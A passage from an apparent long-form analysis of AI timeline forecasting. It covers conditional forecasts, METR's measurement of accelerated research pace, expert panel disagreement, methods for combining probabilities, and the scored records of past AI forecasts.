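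To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a reader has to estimate what people will do. Suppose the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond 2027 is 25%. The overall chance is then 45% (0.75 × 60%), slightly below even. Someone who agreed completely about the technology but put the chance of a slowdown at 5% would get 57%.

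Nobody has a good model of whether a slowdown will happen. Forecasters have years of data on compute, but no close precedent for governments and companies deciding whether to hold back AI research. According to Brinsa, Dario Amodei, who runs one of the companies involved, called in September for the industry to slow down. METR found that his company was moving about twice as fast as before. One person might conclude from this that a slowdown is becoming more likely, and another that competition will prevent it whatever the companies say.

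Leaving human decisions out can still be the right choice. A minister who is considering whether to slow AI development needs to know what will happen if nobody does. An overall forecast would be less useful, since it would already include a guess about what the minister will decide. Conditional forecasts also separate technical disagreements from political ones. They become misleading when a newspaper or an official repeats the date without the condition.

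Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. If governments restrict training and no Superhuman AI Researcher has appeared by the end of 2027, the forecasters could fairly say that their condition was not met, but nobody would learn whether they had been right. People could also argue about whether a modest restriction was "substantial". A forecaster could avoid that dispute by stating in advance what would count, such as a law that caps training compute or a joint pause of at least three months by the leading companies.

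Anthropic's safety policy already ties decisions to measurements of the pace of progress. According to Cotra, the company reaches the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason for the speedup. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed its early-warning threshold.

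A threshold like this gives people reasons to care which side a measurement falls on. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so it would hardly matter to a forecaster, though it could greatly affect a company's obligations.

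### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a forecast of a volcanic eruption, a forecast about AI can help bring about or prevent what it describes. AI depends on investors, companies and governments, who read forecasts and act on them.

Moore's law is the best-known example of a forecast that helped make itself true. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Chip makers came to treat this as a schedule. A company that expected its rivals to double the density of their chips in two years had to fund the research to match them. Makers of chip-building equipment developed new machines for the same date, knowing their customers would want them. From the 1990s the industry published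 shared roadmaps of what each future generation of chips would require.

The trend that Moore's law predicted was steady for decades partly because people expected it to be. But it also depended on physics that allowed components to shrink, and expectations could not remove the physical limits. In 2015 Intel acknowledged that its own doubling time had slipped to about two and a half years.

Forecasts of AI can work in the same way. Suppose a milestone has a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 if investors pay for enough data centres, and a 20% chance if they don't. Suppose also that they will pay only if they believe the chance is above 50%. A trusted forecaster could then publish either number and be accurate, because investors would pay if they believed the 70% forecast and wouldn't if they believed the 20% one. No amount of evidence about the technology can therefore show which number is correct.

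Warnings push in the other direction. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause, or at least to slow down substantially, and they give the nearness of a Superhuman AI Researcher as the reason. If governments believe them and act, it will arrive later than they said. Suppose that without a slowdown the chance of arrival in 2027 is 60%, that a slowdown would prevent it, and that the chance of a slowdown is half of whatever probability p the forecasters publish. The true chance is then:

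0.6 × (1 − p/2)

If the forecasters publish 60%, the true chance falls to 42%. If they then publish 42%, fewer people worry and the chance rises to about 47%. The only forecast that stays true after people read it is 6/13, or about 46%. To find it, the forecasters would need to know how strongly governments react to forecasts as well as how AI works.

Both effects operate at once. The same early date that makes a minister consider a pause may lead an investor to fund another data centre, or convince a company that it can't risk falling behind. Nobody knows which effect is stronger. This hardly matters for forecasts of unimportant milestones, since few people would change their plans because of them, but reactions can move the date furthest for the milestones that matter most to policy.

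### Telling a lasting break from noise

More data should reduce some of the disagreement about November. Anthropic's index will rise by about 15 points a year if the company made a single jump and then returned to its old pace, or by about 29 if the pace has doubled. After six months the two projections will be seven points apart. That gap is probably large enough to distinguish them, since versions of the same underlying model in METR's data differ by less than two points, as far as dprkay can judge from the release dates.

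The mixture of a jump and a moderate acceleration is much harder to rule out. If the earlier slope was 15 points a year, a slope 1.63 times as steep is about 24 points a year. That line would take around a year and a half to fall seven points behind METR's. A Superhuman AI Researcher would already exist by then, according to most of the methods in the November update.

A good test of a trend line should use data that nobody had when drawing it. Epoch AI did this for the earlier break by fitting several kinds of curve, some straight and some bending upwards, and checking how well each predicted scores that weren't used to fit it. METR, Epoch AI and their critics could do the same for 2027 by each publishing the scores they expect from models that don't exist yet. Release dates can also mislead, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, so METR recorded when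 most of Anthropic's employees first had access to it. Without such dates, a change in how long companies hold models back could look like a change in the pace of research.

The tests may be part of the problem. Anthropic's models already do so well on many of them that there is little room to improve. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. dprkay suggests that an index like this may also tend to form straight lines artificially, because people design new tests in response to the latest models and developers train their models with the tests in mind. Scores on new, open-ended research problems would be better evidence, even though people would have to grade them.

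Evidence from outside the index would also help. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests watching revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of compute. If algorithms improve faster than the supply of chips grows, each chip can do more valuable work, so the price of renting one should rise. Revenue is harder to interpret, because Anthropic's rapid growth may have come partly from catching up with OpenAI and could slow now that Anthropic has caught up. The 1.4 figure for all developers doesn't show whether the acceleration extends beyond Anthropic. Similar investigations at OpenAI and Google would help answer that more than any further analysis of Anthropic's scores.

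None of this would show how much of the acceleration comes from AI. For that, Anthropic would have to publish how many researchers it has and how much compute they use for experiments, so that others could subtract the effect of each. A company could measure AI's contribution more directly by giving its newest model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams, making the others wait two months, and comparing what the two groups achieve with the same amount of compute. The company would lose some progress, which companies in a race may not accept.

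If AI is now speeding up its own development, the next model should also arrive sooner and then shorten the wait for the one after it, a pattern that hiring and extra computers would not predict. 凤凰网 suggests watching for this. If Anthropic's index keeps rising at 29 points a year through 2027, the break of late 2025 will have lasted, but the feedback that leads to the earliest predicted dates will not have appeared. If it rises by 40 or 50 points while compute and staff grow no faster than before, the case for a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving very soon will be much stronger.

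## Whether expert disagreement rules out an agreed probability

Better data on Anthropic's pace would narrow one dispute, but planners can treat a date as a matter of risk only if informed people also agree on its probability. They currently don't, but that may change. People who start with very different estimates can converge once they have seen the same evidence, or they can accept a rule for combining their forecasts into one number.

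### How far apart researchers were in 2023

Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. Each respondent gave three estimates for a milestone, such as the years by which they thought it was 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have happened. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which 1,714 people forecast, reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

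The 50% date moved only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then came forward 13 years in the next twelve months. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that time, so some change was reasonable. But for the 32 narrower tasks included in both of the later surveys, the dates came forward by only one year on average, and for 11 of them the dates moved later. Respondents seem to have changed their minds about AI in general more than about particular tasks it might do.

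The average also doesn't show how much individuals differed. An average of 10% by 2027 could come from a group that agrees on 10%, or from one in which a tenth are certain that HLMI will arrive by then and the rest are certain that it won't. The respondents were somewhere in between, and their curves varied widely in both years. The larger sample in 2023 made the average more precise, but Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents had not converged.

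Many AI researchers may not have realised how much they disagree about timelines. When 671 respondents said how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 44% chose "not much" and only 10% chose "a lot". Yet researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

### What divides the expert panel

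The Forecasting Research Institute publishes both the median and the spread of forecasts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 of them estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years.

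| Deadline | A quarter of experts said at most | Median expert | A quarter of experts said at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

For 2040, a tenth of the experts gave a probability of 10% or less, and another tenth gave 95% or more. Computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry gave similar answers as groups, so a minister couldn't resolve the disagreement by choosing which profession to trust.

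The experts also explained their forecasts, and part of the gap between 30% and 81% came from disagreement about what counted as the event and what would bring it about. People with low forecasts tended to read "substantially assist" strictly. Some also thought the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and award, made the early deadlines almost impossible to meet. They often thought the work needed new concepts that current AI methods can't produce, while people with high forecasts mostly thought gradual improvements would be enough, especially with proof-checking software and human help.

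The panel's general outlook changed little over months of shared news. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

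Some of LEAP's questions ask panellists to forecast one another's answers, and the resulting figures are also easy to misread as probabilities of the outcomes. A panellist who expects 30% of the panel to choose an outcome has not given it a 30% chance, and might think it very unlikely. In a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanks the institute for revising its report after titotal explained an error about a question of this type.

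### A Millennium Prize problem as a test

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes him as saying he found the proof "working with Claude". *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers, which confirmed it within a day.

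The proof very probably meets the wording of LEAP's question. Alpöge guided the search, so one could dispute whether AI solved the problem, but MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. One panellist noted that the question's rules require a contribution "likely not producible without AI". That condition looks easy to meet, because mathematicians had tried for more than 160 years without success. The wording may even have been met two months earlier, in September, when OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. If the question required the prize to be awarded, the two-year wait would push the date past 2027 but probably not past 2030.

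This outcome favors an expert who had given 20% by 2027 over one who had given 3%. By Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted both equally should now trust the first nearly seven times as much on this question (20 divided by 3). With their 2040 forecasts instead, the same calculation favors an expert at 81% over one at 30% by a factor of only 2.7. The short-range forecasts therefore separated the experts more sharply, even though the long-range ones were further apart in percentage points.

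This is still one event, and events that a careful forecaster puts at 3% will sometimes happen. The result counts more against the argument that current methods could not contribute to work of this kind, but doubters can still point out that a professional mathematician chose the direction. They can also accept the result and deny that it is much evidence about whether AI could run a hospital or a company.

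### Whether November's evidence brought agreement

METR's report that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before gave forecasters a large piece of shared evidence on a single day. If forecasters disagree about AI mainly because they have different information, their forecasts should have moved closer together afterwards.

Some people changed their forecasts substantially. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He had been changing his mind for three months, partly because of AI's results in mathematics, so METR was only part of the reason.

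Mowshowitz thinks much of this change should have happened months earlier, because the companies had already been describing their internal pace. He also worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed development.

According to Dwarkesh Patel, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless development slows (quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

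Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that those findings concern only the automation of AI research. People with late timelines often accept that AI may take over AI research but doubt the next step, from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. They think AI would first need data from fields outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. METR did not study that step, so its report gives them no reason to change their timelines.

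Tadepalli also tested the claim that AI makes Anthropic's researchers many times faster. If it made each of them seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep using the best AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3. The full effect of AI must be larger, because the comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed, but the result suggests that people give much higher numbers when asked how many times faster AI makes them.

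Patel later recorded a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who disagreed less than he had expected. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives their estimates of the probability that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's is about 20% and Kokotajlo's is more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that either figure calls for serious planning.

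| Forecaster | Milestone | View in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | AI beyond any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
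| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Tadepalli | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Unlikely in 2027 |

The rows can't be compared directly, because taking over AI research is a smaller achievement than overthrowing a government. But few people who responded to METR's report thought it made the automation of AI research look further away, and the main dispute moved to what happens afterwards. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), for example, Tom Davidson updates strongly towards AI soon taking over AI research, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating to superintelligence.

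Whether further evidence will close the remaining gap depends on how forecasters interpret it. Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2030 and another gives it 6%. They then make a series of observations, each of which both consider four times as likely if the milestone will be reached by 2030 as if it won't. After the first observation the gap widens, with forecasts of 86% and 20%, but after the fourth both are at 94% or higher. Forecasters who start far apart can therefore come to agree if they interpret the evidence the same way.

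However, if the second forecaster thinks the observations are equally likely either way, their estimate will stay at 6% no matter how many observations there are. Tadepalli's sceptics are in this position on the step from automated AI research to superintelligence, so another report like METR's, about another AI company, would not change their estimates.

### How to combine two forecasts

A government might combine the experts' numbers instead of waiting for them to agree. The obvious way is to average them, as Grace and colleagues did with whole probability curves. For example, the average of 60% and 6% is 33%.

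Many forecasters prefer to average the odds by taking their geometric mean. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 60% is odds of 1.5 and 6% is odds of about 0.064. The geometric mean of these two odds is the square root of their product, about 0.31, which converts back to a probability of 24%.

| Two forecasts | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
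|---|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | 40% | 38% |
| 60% and 6% | 33% | 24% |
| 60% and 0.6% | 30% | 9% |

If Kokotajlo's figure is about 60%, his estimate and Erdil's are so close that the choice of rule for combining them hardly matters. The choice matters a great deal when one person considers the event nearly impossible. Changing that person's estimate from 6% to 0.6% lowers the average by less than three points, because both figures are close to zero, but it cuts the other rule's result by more than half.

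Each method has a fault that the other avoids. Averaging the probabilities gives different answers depending on whether the two forecasters do it before or after they update on new evidence. If they make the first observation above and then average their new figures of 86% and 20%, they get 53%. If they average first, which gives 33%, and then update on the same observation, they get 66%. The geometric mean of odds gives 55% in either order.

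But the geometric method's result depends on how people divide the future into periods. Suppose the first forecaster gives 60% for arrival by 2030, 38% for the rest of the 2030s and 2% for later or never, while the second gives 6%, 4% and 90%. If they take the geometric mean for each period and rescale the results to total 100%, the chance of arrival by 2030 is 42%, compared with 24% when the only options were "by 2030" and "not by 2030". The ordinary average is 33% in both cases. Under the geometric rule, a single forecast of 0% also makes the combined figure zero, whatever the other forecasters believe.

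LEAP reports the median expert forecast, which avoids that problem but doesn't reflect how far the dissenters are from it. If more than half of a panel gives a probability of 10% or less, the median stays at 10% or below even if everyone else becomes certain the event will happen.

None of these rules takes account of what each person knows. Suppose two experts both start at 20%, study separate evidence and arrive at 50%. Each has found something that multiplies the odds by four, so someone who combined both discoveries would multiply the odds by 16 and get 80%, which is higher than either expert's forecast. If both had read the same report, the right answer would be 50%. The experts' forecasts are the same in both cases, so choosing the right rule requires finding out where they got their information.

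### What lasting disagreement implies

Suppose experts still disagree after they have all seen the evidence. Toby Ord's argument for broad timelines implies that the person at 60% and the person at 6% should move towards each other. If they reach the same forecast, the date becomes a matter of risk.

Under RAND's definition of deep uncertainty, however, being able to calculate a probability from the parties' answers does not mean the parties have agreed on it, particularly if one statistician would calculate 33% and another 24%.

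Ord's conclusion holds only if the experts are about equally reliable. If they aren't, the less reliable ones should revise their estimates more. Giving the better forecaster 80% of the weight produces an average of 49% if that is the expert at 60%, and 17% if it is the expert at 6%. Some evidence suggests that reliability differs. Todd found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But AI improved unusually fast in those months, so anyone who habitually expects fast progress would have scored well, and would score badly after a slowdown.

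The case for deep uncertainty also depends, less obviously, on the experts' reliability, because it requires that neither side has made a mistake a neutral person could identify. If one group had a clearly better record on similar questions, a government could reasonably use that group's probability even if the others still objected.

Both conclusions become weaker if the experts are not independent. Forecasters follow much the same news, so their errors are probably correlated. If the errors of every pair of LEAP's 339 experts had a correlation of 0.5, averaging all their forecasts would remove no more error than averaging those of two independent experts. Agreement across the panel would then be much weaker evidence than agreement among 339 independent experts. Disagreement would also be less informative, because the members of two large camps might mostly be repeating two influential arguments.

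Surveys could help by separating disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. LEAP did this for a question about what share of America's electricity AI would use in 2040. About 46% of the variance in the combined forecast came from disagreement and 54% from individual uncertainty. The same calculation for AGI dates would show whether the combined range is wide because each expert is unsure or because several confident camps disagree. Repeating it after November 2026 would show whether the experts' forecasts had moved closer together.

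Waiting for one result would do little to settle the disagreement. If Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at 60% and Erdil puts it at 20%, the evidence would favour Kokotajlo's view by three to one if it happens and Erdil's by two to one if it doesn't. Neither result would be enough to make a reasonable person abandon their view, so forecasters need many shared questions with early answers. Erdil has made some predictions for 2027, including that AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. These would help decide between the two views only if Kokotajlo gave different odds, and someone who expects superintelligence that year presumably expects these things too.

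It would be more useful for each side to say beforehand how strongly a particular result should count as evidence. Lifland's group and Tadepalli could each estimate how likely AI is to run a month-long project outside software by the end of 2027, first assuming that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive by 2030 and then assuming that it won't, and divide the first estimate by the second. If their ratios are similar, they share enough of a model for evidence to bring their forecasts together, and a combined probability is a reasonable stopgap until it does. If one ratio is ten to one and the other is one to one, meaning that side thinks the result would be no evidence either way, they are in deep uncertainty about that milestone, and no rule for averaging their forecasts will give a number that both have reason to accept.

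## What the record of past forecasts shows

When forecasters disagree, planners can't safely assume that whoever has been right before will be right again. Most of the forecasts that can already be scored are about measurable quantities a few years ahead, such as AI's results on a test. Planners need forecasts of general milestones, some of them decades away, and skill at predicting test scores may not extend to those.

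### Sixty years of predicted dates

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when machines would match people's mental abilities. They reduced each to a single date, using the midpoint of any range. Predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third of those in their main group (21 of 62) put AI between 16 and 25 years after the day of the forecast, which is soon enough to interest an audience but far enough away that the forecaster is unlikely to be held to it. The data did not fit the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before they die, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

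Armstrong and Sotala now agree that the result their paper became known for, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, came from a mistaken comparison. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the mistake to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. People working specifically on general AI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

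Fifteen of the predicted dates had passed by 2012, and the forecasters who chose them had placed human-level AI about as many years ahead as everyone else. This record is less damning than it looks, because human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every date that had passed had to be wrong. A forecast of "in twenty years" made in 1965 was badly wrong, but the same forecast made in 2007 pointed to 2027, which several forecasters now take seriously.

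The paper's better argument is that people become good at judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody who predicts human-level AI gets that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also thought that people are much better at predicting how long hard work will take than when an insight will come. For example, they thought nobody could predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved. The proof came in November 2026, much earlier than most of LEAP's experts had expected.

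### What researchers expected in 2016

The 352 researchers who answered the 2016 survey also gave dates for 32 narrower tasks, and many of those dates have now passed. Levermore (2023) judged that AI could do ten of the tasks by February 2023, compared with the roughly nine that the researchers' forecasts implied.

He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything that much sooner.

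So the forecasters had the overall pace about right. The score is weaker evidence that they knew which tasks would come first, because giving every task the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as well. Their true score may be slightly better, since Levermore's method rounded many forecasts down. Shuffling their dates at random among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31, but he reports only one shuffle.

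Grading the forecasts also takes judgement. In a discussion under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a second grader also found the researchers well calibrated but disagreed with Levermore about individual tasks. A member of the survey team thought that sorting long lists and writing Python code should not count, because the questions required a particular kind of neural network. *Atari early* reports that a DeepMind program beat the human baseline on all 57 standard Atari games and says this probably settles the survey's Atari question, but Levermore counted that task as not done.

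Then came a puzzle. In 2022 Katja Grace put the same questions to a new group of researchers, keeping the wording even for tasks that AI had already done. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), compared the two sets of answers:

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | When AI did it, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
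| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not by mid-2023 |

The 2022 group predicted that AI would first win at poker eight years later than it actually had. Perhaps they assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something that had already happened. But ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges thought it accomplished five more of the tasks, which the researchers had predicted were four to ten years away.

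Alexander suspects that people asked about a task they have never thought about pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, not a particular date. If "about six years" feels right for a medium-hard problem, they will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI then manages the task in 2023, the first forecast will look much better than the second, though both came from the same reasoning. Over the six years between the surveys, the forecast date for the typical task moved three years later, about half the shift we would expect if everyone answered this way.

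The 2016 researchers were about right, on the whole, over six years, but their long-range answers fared worse. They expected AI to take fifty years to do the theorem task, yet within ten it had contributed to solving two Millennium Prize problems. The task also requires AI to come up with the theorems, so this work may not fully meet it, but the forecast still looks decades too late.

### Tournament forecasts and one-year forecasts

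The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more demanding exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. They also disagreed about timing. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which 22 people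 with opposed views looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group started at a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, which the institute scored in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

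| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results aren't independent, because unexpectedly fast progress in language models would raise all four. They are therefore much weaker evidence for the experts than the odds of about 65 to one that independent results would give. The experts were too hopeful about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts may simply expect their own fields to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI. Over all 38 questions the two groups were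 about equally accurate, and neither beat a formula that extended the current trend.

Forecasts one year ahead have been more accurate. For Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 421 people, most of them new to the field, predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for difficult mathematics (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and for machine-learning research problems. It was somewhat too high for software repairs and 20 points too low for cybersecurity. Their worst miss was on revenue, where they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

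Even a forecast for the next few months can fail when progress speeds up. In April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was an hour and a half, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long it would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

### The grading of AI 2027

AI 2027 is unusual among long-range forecasts because it contains many checkable intermediate predictions. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded those for 2025. For each quantity, they divided the actual pace of change by the pace in the scenario, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, in the scenario the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so its valuation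 rose at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, though the figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the two averaged within each category first, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
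| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

Coding uplift was also well behind. By late 2025 it had only reached the level at which the scenario began. One of the graders commented that this grade was arguably unfair, because the AI Futures Project had overestimated uplift at the start, before METR published a study in which AI slowed programmers down. The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the mistaken graph the authors had circulated.

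In July they raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. Part of the rise may come from dropping the older predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025, from the grading. Their biggest error by then was expecting many more Americans to name AI as an important problem. The survey they used showed no increase.

These are respectable results for such a detailed scenario, but they mostly test its least distinctive part, since anyone who extended the trends of early 2025 would have predicted something similar for that year. AI 2027's distinctive claim is that AI then speeds up its own development. In November, the group estimated that this speedup was ahead of the scenario.

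### How the forecasters' medians moved

While AI progress was slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted, its authors moved their forecasts later. Lifland's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was 2032 in December 2024 and 2031 when AI 2027 came out. It moved to 2033 in July 2025, after the group corrected its model and a METR study found that AI tools slowed the programmers it tested. It moved to 2035 in November, when he saw early results from the replacement model.

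In 2026 the forecasts moved back to earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in the spring, and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's moved from the early 2030s to January 2030. The November revision moved the group's dates earlier again.

Other forecasts have swung more. The forecast on one Metaculus question about general AI started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about 15 years and then dropped sharply in April 2022. Alexander could find no good reason for the rise, and thought the papers that prompted the second drop mostly confirmed what people already believed.

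The number of such reversals alone can't show whether they were reasonable. Critics can take them as a sign that forecasters are following the news, but people should change their minds when they learn something, and much of Lifland's move in 2025 came from finding errors in a model.

### Testing revisions before the event

We can test forecast revisions before AI arrives, because a rational forecaster can't expect to revise in a particular direction. Someone who says 40% today but expects to say 50% next month should say 50% now.

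Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a test from this. They measure a forecaster's uncertainty about a yes-or-no event as p(1 − p), where p is the probability. It is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in p and adding up the squares. If a forecaster goes from p to q, then:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

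The left-hand side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. The right-hand side averages zero because a rational forecaster's next probability q equals p on average. Expected movement over any period therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people who change their minds a lot should, on average, end up more certain.

Suppose someone tosses a coin twice and we follow the probability of two heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

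Now take an invented forecaster who gives these probabilities for AGI, under some fixed definition, by 2030:

| Date of forecast | Probability | Uncertainty | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.4 | 0.24 | – |
| June | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| December | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

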